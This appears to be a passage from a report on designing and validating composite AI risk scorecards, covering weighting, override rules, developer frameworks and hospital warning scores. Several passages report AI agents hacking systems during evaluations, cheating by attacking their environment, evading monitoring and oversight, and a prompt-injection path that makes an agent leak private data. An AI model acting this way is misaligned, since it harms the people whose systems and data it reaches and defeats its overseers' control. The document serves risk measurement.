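Fitting the weights can easily lose more accuracy than that. With only 30 systems, the weaker component's observed correlation would be negative about one time in seven by chance. The fitted formula would then give a real danger sign a negative weight. Equal weighting rules out this error, which is why it does best in small samples. With thousands of cases, the fitted weights become stable and usually predict better, though the gain can be small, as it was for the organ subscores in the cardiac unit.

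Equal weights work only if a higher score on each component goes with more harm. If the second component's correlation with harm were −0.2, the total's correlation with harm would be 0.14 instead of 0.42, much worse than if the designer left that component out.

AI risk scores easily meet the condition about small samples, but they less clearly meet the one about direction. The direction is obvious for some components, such as help with making a weapon, but not for others. A model that refuses more requests may be safer or just less useful, and for some propensities the safe range is in the middle of the scale.

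The same test can correlate positively or negatively with safe behavior, depending on how researchers score it. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models' R-Judge scores with their avoidance of blackmail and leaks, after adjusting for general knowledge. The correlation was 0.41 when they scored models by the share of harmless records correctly cleared, and −0.46 when they used the share of unsafe records correctly flagged. With so few models, both figures may be largely noise, in which case nobody knows whether a good R-Judge score should raise or lower a risk total.

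Equal weighting also assumes that all the components are meant to predict a single outcome. Dawes's examples met this condition, with outcomes such as success in graduate school, but cyber offence, biological misuse and manipulation lead to different harms. Within one of these domains, equal weights are a sensible default for several tests whose scores all relate to harm in the same direction. Across domains, the weights must also reflect how bad each kind of harm is compared with the others, which incident data cannot determine.

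## When should one bad component decide the result?

A designer who can't justify weights for cyber offence, biological misuse and manipulation could instead use an override rule, in which any one component past its threshold decides the result. Such a rule suits some kinds of danger better than others, and it can block a surprising number of safe systems.

### One danger is enough, or several conditions must hold

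Sometimes any one of several dangers, such as biological misuse or cyber offence, is enough for a catastrophe. If the dangers are independent and *p*ᵢ is the yearly probability that danger *i* leads to a catastrophe, the probability of at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

When the probabilities are small, *P* is close to their sum. So if component scores were probabilities of equally bad disasters, it would be right to add them, and using only the highest score would understate the risk of a system with many moderate dangers. But test scores aren't probabilities, and equal steps on a test probably don't add equal amounts of risk. For example, a model that gets a novice halfway to a working weapon may add almost no risk.

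Suppose that every 20 points on a component multiplies the yearly probability of catastrophe by 10, and that a score of 100 means 1%. The invented systems A (50 on all four components) and B (20, 20, 60 and 100) have the same mean, but A's yearly risk is about 0.013% and B's is about 1.01%. B is therefore about 80 times as dangerous, and 99% of its risk comes from biology, the component scored 100. Under this assumption, the maximum summarizes risk much better than the mean does. If risk rose in proportion to the score instead, the two systems would be equally dangerous and the mean would be the right summary. Nobody has measured how risk rises with these scores for AI, so the case for letting the highest component decide the result depends on a plausible guess.

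Other harms need several conditions at once. For a criminal to get a working cyberattack from a model, the model has to be able to produce it and willing to help, and the filter has to miss the answer. In this case the probabilities multiply, as in another invented example:

| | System with a strong filter | System with a weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce the attack | 90% | 50% |
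| It agrees to help | 90% | 50% |
| The filter misses the answer | 1% | 50% |
| Mean | 60% | 50% |
| Minimum | 1% | 50% |
| Product | 0.8% | 12.5% |

The mean makes the first system look riskier, although attempts to misuse the second succeed about 15 times as often. The minimum and the product both rank the two systems correctly.

The product is accurate only if each percentage is measured on cases that met the earlier conditions. If a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and its filter misses 10% of harmful answers, multiplying gives 1%. But the same disguised wording might get past both, so the true figure could be as high as 10%. The minimum gives this upper limit, because the conditions can't all hold more often than the rarest of them does. The minimum is the more cautious choice when nobody has tested the safeguards together.

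Most AI risks involve both structures, so it makes sense to combine capability, willingness and safeguards within each domain first, and then look for the worst domain. An override rule based only on refusals would fail a model that complies with every request but has no dangerous capabilities.

### A total that hides three maximum scores

In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) add up component scores where letting one bad component decide the result might seem more natural. They vet "skills", packages of instructions and code that people publish for AI agents to install. In one campaign, attackers put 1,184 malicious skills into a single marketplace.

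A language model reads each skill and gives it 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk | 2 | Outside text can take over the skill's instructions |
| Data gravity | 1.5 | The skill can reach secrets such as private keys or health records |
| Action irreversibility | 1.5 | It takes permanent actions, such as deletions or payments |
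| Blast radius | 2 | Harm can spread to other organisations |
| Chain amplification | 2 | It makes other skills much more dangerous |

The Skill Agentic Risk Score multiplies each result by its weight, adds them up and divides by 2.7, which gives a scale from 0 to 10. A skill below 4.0 counts as "benign", one from 4.0 to 6.9 as "suspicious" and one from 7.0 as "malicious". Some possible profiles, in the order of the table above, show what the sum can hide:

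| Profile | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 6.67 | Suspicious |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6.67 | Suspicious |
| 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 3.33 | Benign |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.33 | Benign |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.22 | Benign |

The first skill scores the maximum on all three of the heaviest dimensions and still falls short of "malicious". No skill with zeros on two dimensions can reach 7.0, however bad the other three are. The third skill can read private keys and make irreversible payments, but the formula puts it in the same band as a skill that scores 1 on every dimension.

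The researchers gave less weight to data and irreversibility because these amplify the harm from an attack but don't give an attacker access. That is a reason to multiply by them, but the formula adds them, just as CORTEX adds its modifiers.

The sum did better on real skills than these profiles suggest. Hossain and colleagues tested 78 confirmed malicious skills and 22 harmless ones, and their method rated all 78 at least "suspicious" and all 22 "benign". Applying the formula to their average dimension scores gives totals between 5.1 and 6.6 for the different types of attack, compared with 1.7 for the harmless skills. Real malicious skills seem to score fairly high on several dimensions at once, which suits a sum. An attacker who knew the formula could still try to design a skill with a lopsided profile.

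Only 6 of the 78 were labeled "malicious". The formula is only partly responsible, because the label also requires evidence that the skill did something harmful in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). A skill reaches the sandbox only if the language model and a separate marketplace scanner both flag it. Of 19 skills that relied on prompt injection, the scanner ClawScan flagged three and VirusTotal flagged none, so based on those two scanners' results, at least 16 could not have reached the sandbox. Requiring several kinds of evidence is reasonable before accusing a skill's author of malice, but it is a poor way to decide which skills deserve a closer look.

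Scoring errors can also put a result on the wrong side of any threshold. When the researchers changed the language model that acted as judge, the average score fell from 5.06 to 1.74, a bigger drop than the width of the "suspicious" band.

### How developers decide

The leading AI companies set separate thresholds for each risk domain. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve developers' policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, had one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. A higher threshold covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Each threshold required its own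 safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains, each with two thresholds:

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself |
| Cyber offence | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
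| AI self-improvement | Is worth a good mid-career engineer as an assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or makes it about five times as fast for several months |

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches High capability in biology or cyber offence. If a model reaches Critical capability in any domain, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A model that reaches High in biology needs biological safeguards even if it is very poor at hacking.

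The thresholds affect how much each domain influences the result, much as weights do in an average. OpenAI ties them to one definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If it set the cyber threshold lower, cyber offence would decide more cases. The choice of domains also affects the result. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked list in 2025 because it didn't fit that definition, so no persuasion result, however alarming, can trigger an override under this framework.

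OpenAI's framework lets any one domain trigger action, and it considers capability and safeguards together within that domain. The automated tests have preset warning levels, but crossing one doesn't by itself decide whether OpenAI will release a model. An internal safety group weighs all the evidence, can ask for deeper testing, and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cyber offence. By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm that level. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Because the decision was based on cyber results, good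 behaviour in other domains could not lower the rating.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model that reached Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and then concluded that they were sufficient for release. At first, it limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. A developer can restrict a model this narrowly only if it knows which component is the problem.

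OpenAI's main evidence on misuse is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by a factor of almost five, from 41% to 8.5%. But Astra is also better at hacking, and if each successful request could do five times as much damage, the gain from better refusals would disappear.

Propensity affected the decisions too. In July, OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both this incident and Astra's early cyber results as reasons for stronger safeguards in training. Hacking skill is more worrying in models that may use it without permission. OpenAI later gave its models very hard tasks with tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding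 systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, although Astra's result is weaker evidence if it recognised that it was being tested.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the same company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the safeguards. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards in a domain if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must announce the change, keep its protections stronger than the rival's and find that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

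### What the EU's Code asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers who sign it to determine that each systemic risk they have identified is acceptable and that the overall systemic risk is acceptable too. If any one of these risks or the overall risk is not acceptable, they may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. They must hold back, restrict or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again.

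A model with one unacceptable component should fail, however low its overall risk is. It can also fail on overall risk when every component passes. Suppose a developer accepts a yearly chance of disaster of up to 1% for each risk and up to 3% overall. A model with five independent risks of 0.9% each passes every separate check but fails overall, because its combined risk is 4.4%.

The Code gives no formula for the overall risk, so developers have to propose and defend their own method. For each separate risk, they must define measurable tiers, based at least on capability, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer that follows the Code, suggests a cyber tier for models with a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours.

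The Code also requires a safety margin, because testers may not find everything a model can do and attackers may bypass its safeguards. A developer using METR's eight-hour tier might act when a model reaches four hours. The margin catches dangerous models earlier but also stops more models that would have been safe.

### How often an override rule stops safe systems

An override rule gives a system as many chances to fail as it has components. If each of six independent components wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of safe systems, the share of safe systems with at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. With 20 components it is 64%. If 2 systems in every 100 are dangerous and the six-component rule catches both, it stops about 28 systems, of which 26 are safe.

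Correlated components wrongly flag fewer safe systems, because the same systems tend to fail several of them. If all six components always agree, the false alarm rate stays at 5%. Many AI safety tests are only weakly correlated, which suggests that an AI scorecard would often be closer to the independent case. More testing increases false alarms, just as extra trials lower a worst-case score within a benchmark.

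Making each threshold stricter reduces false alarms but also misses more dangerous systems. If only 5% of safe systems are to be stopped overall, each of the six components can raise a false alarm for only about 0.85% of them. Suppose safe systems' scores on each component follow a bell curve, and a dangerous system scores 2.5 standard deviations above their average on one component and is ordinary on the rest. The lenient thresholds stop this system 85% of the time, and the strict ones only 56%.

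A mean of the six components can have the same overall false-alarm rate of 5%, which allows a fair comparison with the strict override rule:

| Dangerous system | Stopped by the override rule | Stopped by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| One component raised by 2.5 standard deviations | 56% | 27% |
| All six components raised by 1 standard deviation | 40% | 79% |

The override rule is twice as good as the mean at catching a system with one severe problem, but half as good at catching one with six modest problems. Someone who doesn't know which kind of system to expect has a reason to use both methods.

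What an alarm leads to matters as much as how often it occurs. A false-alarm rate of 26% may be quite acceptable if an alarm only prompts a second test, but if it bans the system, that rate would be hard to defend for anything short of a catastrophe. With a second test that is independent and equally reliable, only about 1.5% of safe systems would fail the same component twice. The second test would also let some dangerous systems through, because a dangerous component that each test catches 80% of the time would fail both only 64% of the time. A second test with the same flaw as the first would not correct the errors that flaw causes.

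Thresholds also allow a tiny difference in a score to lead to a very different decision. A developer could stop improving its safeguards or looking for hidden abilities as soon as a model scores just below the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) reduces this problem by applying some protections before a model reaches the company's critical levels, and in April 2026 it added another set of levels in some domains.

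### Early-warning scores in hospitals

Hospitals face the same choice when they monitor ward patients for signs of getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for abnormal breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and for needing extra oxygen. A total of 0 to 4 means low risk, 5 or 6 means medium risk, and at 7 or more staff call in a rapid-response team. No single measurement can give more than 3 points, so a patient with one extreme reading and six normal ones counts as low risk by the total. Many hospitals therefore add an override for a single extreme reading.

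The NEWS total ranks patients well. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* covered 1.5 million hospital stays at 28 American hospitals, and NEWS was better than four other scores at separating patients who died from those who survived. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* reported an AUROC of 0.881 for NEWS in predicting death within 24 hours, based on 48,898 admissions at five British hospitals of patients at risk of one type of breathing failure. The revised version, NEWS2, did slightly worse, at 0.860. These results support using a total, but neither study compared the total with a single extreme reading.

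*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* argues that reacting to one warning sign works better than NEWS, partly because it has a lower threshold for calling the team. A lower threshold nearly always catches more patients because it raises more alarms. To show that single signs are better in themselves, researchers would have to compare the two methods at the same number of alarms, as in the table above.

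Better alarms also don't guarantee better outcomes. A 2021 review by Cochrane, an organisation that surveys medical research, concluded that early-warning scores and response teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned admissions to intensive care. Staff still have to respond in time with a treatment that works, just as a developer has to respond in time with effective measures when its model crosses a threshold.

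The success of NEWS is a weaker argument for totals in AI than in medicine. A serious illness often disturbs breathing, pulse and blood pressure together, so most dying patients probably have scores more like those in the second row of the table than the first. But an AI model that is dangerous in biology may show no sign of it in tests of manipulation.

### Dangers that come from moderate scores

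An override rule would miss some dangers because no single component is extreme. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads text from outside, has access to private data and can send messages. Each ability is common and useful, but together they let an attacker use instructions hidden in a web page to make the agent send out the private data. Neither the maximum nor an average of the three scores would reveal the problem, because the danger comes from how the abilities work together.

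Chain amplification is meant to score this, but it rates one skill at a time, when the agent's other skills are unknown. Running the whole system can reveal more. In one of the researchers' tests, a skill described only as a way to update other skills led an agent to try to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed because it needed an administrator's password, a requirement nobody had chosen as a safeguard. The researchers point out that many automated systems don't ask for one.

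Moderate abilities can also weaken the protection against every other danger. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to work alone for long periods could evade the company's monitoring and so undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks. Suppose monitoring stops 99% of a model's harmful actions but only 95% of a slightly more skilled version's. Five times as much harm would then get through in every domain that relies on the monitoring, even if the model's biology and manipulation scores haven't changed.

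A designer can write override rules for combinations, such as extra restrictions for any agent with all three of the abilities in the web-page example. But ten components make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and a rule for each would bring back the false alarms on a larger scale. If each pair's rule wrongly stopped 1% of safe systems, independently of the others, together they would stop 36%. Intensive care researchers could find the deadliest pairs of failing organs in death records. AI developers have no such records, so they have to choose the combinations by working out, step by step, how an attack or a loss of control could happen.

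## How should an AI risk scorecard be built and tested?

Tracing how an attack could unfold, step by step, is a way to find dangerous combinations of abilities, and also a way to build a whole scorecard. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes ten steps for building indexes that rank countries, from defining the concept to designing the charts. Most of them carry over to AI, with two changes: gaps in the evidence should stay visible, and the uncertainty of each component should be clear before anyone picks a formula for a total. That gives this order:

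1. Name the decision and who will make it.
2. List the harms and the path that leads to each.
3. Choose measures of capability, propensity and safeguards on each path.
4. Fix each scale against anchors that mean something.
5. Mark missing evidence as missing.
6. Put a range on every figure.
7. Choose an aggregation rule, or decide not to publish a total.

The handbook recommends documenting the choices at the end of each step. This also makes it harder to change them quietly after the results are known.

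### From a decision to a set of measures

In this worked example, a regulator has to decide whether to allow the general sale of Heron, an invented AI assistant that writes code and can operate a user's computer. A bank deciding whether to connect Heron to its payment system could use much of the same evidence, but it would care about different harms and accept different levels of risk.

The regulator should write down how each harm would come about before looking at any benchmarks because, as the OECD handbook warns, "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) does this for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In its example, a moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to collect email addresses at small companies, write the malicious software and draft convincing messages.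 Each step takes less skill and time with AI, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. The regulator should then measure whether the model can do these steps, whether it agrees to do them, and whether anything stops it.

A path also helps keep irrelevant measures out. The handbook criticises indexes that mix inputs with outputs, such as an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. Adding the size of a developer's safety team to test results in an AI scorecard would be the same mistake.

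The handbook also advises starting from what is desirable to measure, not from what is available. A benchmark's label is not enough to establish what it measures. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the bias test BBQ mostly tracks reasoning, and they add that it is often the only bias result developers report for commercial models. A low capability score could also be an artefact of the test, because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will have.

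Two measures on one path can be highly correlated without either being redundant. In an index of companies' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the handbook leaves open whether to count them as one thing or two. On Heron's cyber path, refusals and the output filter may well be correlated across models, but both belong in the scorecard because either can stop an attack.

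### Scales, gaps and ranges

In tests of Heron's cyber skills, it completes 60% of attack tasks that take an expert a day. It agrees to 10% of disguised requests for such attacks, and its filter misses 20% of the harmful answers that result. Multiplying these gives 1.2%, an estimate of the share of serious attempts that would succeed. (The filter has to be tested on answers that Heron really gave, for the reason explained in the previous section.)

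Before the tests, the regulator's panel set a limit for each domain. The limit is 2% for cyber offence but 0.5% for biological misuse, because a single biological success could kill far more people. A component score is the result as a percentage of the limit, so a cyber offence result of 1.2% becomes 60, and a score of 100 means the system is at the limit in any domain. The handbook calls this kind of scale distance to a reference. Unlike min-max rescaling, it gives Heron the same score whichever other systems are in the comparison. But the limits are value judgements, and they act like weights because halving a limit doubles the score.

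In biology, Heron handles 40% of the planning tasks and agrees to 5% of disguised requests, but nobody has tested the filter. The handbook's third step is to estimate missing values. That can be reasonable when the gaps are random or when other known facts explain them. It is much harder to justify when a value is missing because of what it is, as when people with high incomes decline to report them. No statistical test can detect this kind of gap, and it is likely in AI because developers may skip tests that could produce embarrassing results. The handbook quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called filling in missing data "both seductive and dangerous" because it lets people believe the data are complete.

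The regulator can calculate bounds on the score instead. Without a filter, 40% × 5% = 2% of attempts would succeed. The rate would be zero with a perfect filter and 2% with a useless one, so the score lies between 0 and 400. This range is very wide, but the developer can work out from the same calculation that it has to prove the filter misses no more than 25% of harmful answers.

The other ranges reflect the limited number of tests. In the cyber tests, Heron completed 120 of 200 tasks and accepted 100 of 1,000 requests, and its filter missed 20 of 100 harmful answers. These results give the score of 60 an approximate 95% interval of 38 to 94. About three-quarters of that uncertainty comes from the filter, so testing it on more harmful answers would narrow the range fastest.

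| Domain | Can do it | Agrees or tries | Safeguard misses it | Gets through | Limit | Score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 60% | 10% | 20% | 1.2% | 2% | 60 (38–94) |
| Biological misuse | 40% | 5% | Not tested | 0–2% | 0.5% | Unknown (0–400) |
| Loss of control | 30% | 2% | 50% | 0.3% | 1% | 30 (16–58) |
| Manipulation | 8% | 50% | No safeguard (100%) | 4% | 5% | 80 (64–100) |

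To assess the risk of loss of control, testers gave Heron 1,000 chances to get around human oversight. It tried in 2% of them, and the monitoring system missed half of those attempts. When the testers told it to try, it succeeded 30% of the time. In the manipulation test, Heron changed the minds of 8% of test readers who had not been swayed by an ordinary leaflet.

The intervals account for sampling error at most. They don't allow for attackers who find better methods after release, or for a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. The upper bound for biology leaves out sampling error too, and including it would raise the bound to about 550. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk standards don't require a single value for each risk, and that a numerical score can give a false sense of precision. The EU's Code also accepts risk matrices, probability distributions and verbal ratings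 such as "moderate". For biology, reporting "not established" would be more honest than reporting any number in the middle of the range.

### What three readers would see

A plain mean of Heron's four scores depends almost entirely on the missing biology score. The mean is 43 if the publisher counts biology as zero, 57 if it leaves biology out, and 143 if the filter turns out to be useless. Suppose the publisher leaves biology out and prints 57.

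| Reader | Given only the total of 57 | Given the risk profile |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Well under 100, so approve | Biology could be at four times the limit, and manipulation may be at its limit |
| Buyer (a bank) | Worse than a rival system's 45 | Far better than the rival on loss of control |
| Developer | Work on manipulation, the quickest way to a lower total | Test the biology filter first |

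With the profile, the regulator could delay the sale until someone has tested the filter, or allow it with biology questions blocked. An override rule that fails any system over the limit can't be applied before that test, so it also needs a provision for missing results.

The rival system scores 40 on cyber offence, 35 on biology, 75 on loss of control and 30 on manipulation. A bank that lets an assistant move money should worry most about the assistant acting against instructions, which the loss-of-control score covers. The rival's score there is much worse than Heron's 30, even though its mean risk score is lower, at 45 to Heron's 57.

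The developer could halve Heron's manipulation score by training it to refuse half the requests it now accepts. That would cut the total from 57 to 43 without reducing the biological risk.

If the regulator wants to print a total beside the profile, it has to choose weights, which the OECD handbook calls essentially value judgements. This includes equal weights, which can disguise the lack of any basis for the choice. Alternatively, each expert can divide a fixed number of points among the components, though this becomes too taxing with more than about 10 or 12 components. The regulator should then run a sensitivity analysis. The Joint Research Centre's COIN Tool implements many of the handbook's recommendations.

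There is no agreed rule for combining separate AI risks into a judgment of the whole system. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from traditional risk management called "globally at least equivalent", under which a higher risk in one place is acceptable if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. Under this principle, Heron's developer could offset a weak biology filter with stronger cyber protection. To accept that, the regulator would have to know how many cyberattacks are as bad as one biological attack. Ziosi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

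### Repeated tests and different graders

The first check on the finished scorecard is to run it again on the same system. If Heron complies with 10% of 1,000 cyber requests in one run, the rate in a second run should usually be within about 2.6 percentage points of that. A rate of 14% would suggest that the model, its settings or the grading had changed.

The next check is whether different graders give the same answer. Raw agreement can mislead, because two graders who both mark nearly everything as safe will agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

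kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each mark half the replies as harmful and agree on 90% of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each marks only 5% as harmful and they agree on 95% of all replies, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.47.

Emmerson and colleagues used two language models as graders and found, encouragingly, that the models agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Agreement (kappa) with the human raters was 0.78 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.82 between the two humans. But the comparison used at most 95 replies, so the margin of error is roughly 0.12 either way. Agreement was weaker for manipulation, at 0.66 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the loss-of-control figures are based on five replies.

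Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to grade 12 of the replies, 10 of them about weapons, judging by the sample sizes. Its perfect agreement with people on weapons therefore covers only 5 of 15 replies. Here too, whether a grade is missing probably depends on what it would have been, because a grader is most likely to refuse the most dangerous material. The two graders come from the companies whose models rank first and second on the index. The published agreement figures combine all developers' models, so readers can't tell from them whether a grader is more lenient towards its own company's models.

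An automated grader can agree well with the correct labels on a small sample and still badly misestimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. Suppose a grader misses 10% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. On a sample that is half harmful, its kappa against the correct labels would be 0.89. But if only 0.1% of real replies are harmful, it will flag about 1.1% of them, eleven times the true rate, and almost all the flagged replies will be safe. Anyone using an automated grader to measure rare behaviour should have people read the replies it flags and a random sample of those it passes.

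### New systems, calibration and extra information

A score nearly always fits the systems its designers used to build it, so to test it fairly, they should fix the measures, limits and formula, then apply them to systems released later. They should also leave out one developer's systems at a time, because a formula tuned on one company's models may reflect that company's habits. Desai and colleagues address a similar problem in their confidence intervals by resampling whole families of models rather than individual models.

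A correlation with a later outcome is evidence for a score, but other explanations have to be ruled out. The OECD handbook compares an index of countries' technological achievement with national income per person and finds that they share 47% of their variation. It warns that technology may make countries rich, or rich countries may buy more technology. It also recommends first removing from the index any component that is part of the outcome. Similarly, an AI risk score could correlate with reported incidents only because capable models have both higher risk scores and more users to report incidents.

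To check calibration, a new team of testers could try to get cyberattacks from Heron and see whether about 1.2% of their attempts succeed. Predictions about incidents take much longer to check. If 20 releases each have a 10% chance of a serious incident, the expected number of incidents is two, but luck alone would produce four or more about 13% of the time.

Finally, researchers should check whether the components improve prediction once the total is known. As with the organ subscores, they can fit one model with the total alone and another that adds components, then compare the two on new systems. Before doing so, they can use Haberman's test to drop components that are too noisy to report. With only a few dozen systems, it is safer to choose one or two components in advance than to try them all and keep whichever does best. Researchers should also compare predicted with actual harm among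 systems that have the same total but different profiles, because a good overall fit can hide large errors, as it did with the invented intensive-care patients.

### Whether the score improves decisions

A score can rank systems well and still lead to worse decisions than a cruder one. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes this point about medicine, where discrimination and calibration don't settle whether a model is useful in the clinic. The usual remedy is decision curve analysis, which weighs the cases a rule catches against its false alarms:

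Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP (true positives) is the number of bad cases that the rule catches, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and *n* is the number of cases. The threshold *p* is the lowest probability of harm at which the decision-maker would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

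In an invented example, 10 of 200 AI systems will cause a serious incident if released. A rule based on the total delays 20 systems, including 6 of the 10. A rule based on the profile delays 50, including 9 of the 10. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit of the profile rule is 9/200 − 41/200 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.034, the same as delaying 6.8 of the dangerous systems and no safe ones.

| Threshold | A missed dangerous system is as bad as | Total | Profile | Delay every system |
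|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 false alarms | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 false alarms | 0.022 | 0.022 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 4 false alarms | 0.013 | −0.006 | −0.188 |

At a threshold of 20%, the profile rule is worse than releasing everything, which has a net benefit of zero. The profile rule catches three more dangerous systems than the total does but delays 27 more safe ones, so it is the better of the two only for someone who would accept more than nine delays to prevent one incident. The AUROC is higher for the profile rule (0.84 against 0.76), but it doesn't account for how many delays the decision-maker would accept.

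Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest thinking of the threshold as a preference, and recommend a model if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. Neither rule here has the highest benefit across the range. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, and regulators and developers surely do too. A developer loses money on every delay, while the public bears much of the harm from an incident. Whoever reports a net benefit should therefore say whose preferences it uses.

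Net benefit also counts every incident as equally bad. A leak of customer records and a biological attack would each add one to TP, so net benefit is better calculated separately for each domain, with a lower threshold for biology.

### A study that is feasible now

A study could test an AI scorecard against misbehaviour that happens often enough to be counted, but not against catastrophes. Williams and colleagues have already registered predictions for OpenAI's models before a release. A larger study could cover eight developers with about five releases each over two years.

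An independent group would score each system shortly before release, with its final safeguards on. It would deposit the scores, predicted rates and analysis code in a registry that nobody can edit afterwards. After release, each developer would draw a random sample of conversations and run an agreed grader on them inside its own systems, so that the conversations stay private. People who didn't know the scores would check a share of the grader's decisions. The developer would hand over the counts and the number of conversations.

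Suitable outcomes include falsely claiming to have finished a task, agreeing to clearly criminal cyber requests, and using deception to persuade. With 200,000 conversations per system, a behaviour that occurs 20 times in 100,000 would produce about 40 cases, enough to estimate its rate to within about 30%. For biological misuse, the study would need a substitute outcome, such as whether new testers can get past the safeguards in a fixed number of hours.

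The registered analysis should name one main question, such as whether the profile predicts these rates more accurately than the total does. With forty independent releases, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.43 between a score and an outcome. Releases from the same company aren't independent, which lowers that chance, so the study could find only strong predictors.

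Researchers should set rules in advance for handling changes to a system and responses to its scores. Developers often change a model or its filters after release, and each major change should end one observation period and begin another with new scores. A useful score can also look wrong because people acted on it. If a high cyber score leads a developer to add a filter and attacks then fail, the score will appear to have exaggerated the danger. Researchers should therefore record what people did in response and score the system again.

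It will be hard to keep the researchers independent of developers. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external assessments in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto bad results. The agreement with the developer should give the researchers the right to publish whatever they find, and a pooled fund could pay for their work. Since only developers have the conversations, regulators may have to require them to participate before they can release a system.

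Medicine offers an example of how to report such a study. According to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, reviews found that papers on prediction models often left out key facts, such as which patients the model was for or what it contained. Without these facts, other researchers couldn't check or use the results. This led in 2015 to TRIPOD, a checklist of 22 items that researchers should report. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guidance to cover machine learning. Some researchers commit to following the guidance before they have any results, as in *Predictive modelling of clinically significant depressive symptoms*, a published plan for a study of heart-surgery patients in two Swiss hospitals.

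A checklist for AI studies should require researchers to report the exact model version, its standing instructions, tools and safeguards, the number of attempts per task, every test they ran or skipped, and how they handled missing results. A checklist can't fix a bad study, but it lets readers judge whether a study was done well.

### Testing the readers

A scorecard can be accurate and still mislead its users. The OECD says composite indexes are "easily and often misinterpreted by users" and blames a lack of transparency about how they are made.

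The survey by Emmerson and colleagues is a start. They recruited 21 people who were easy to reach, let them explore the dashboard freely, and asked them to rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. These are the numbers who gave a 4 or 5:

| Statement | Out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can easily find the source, method and limits behind a score | 15 |
| I can distinguish missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
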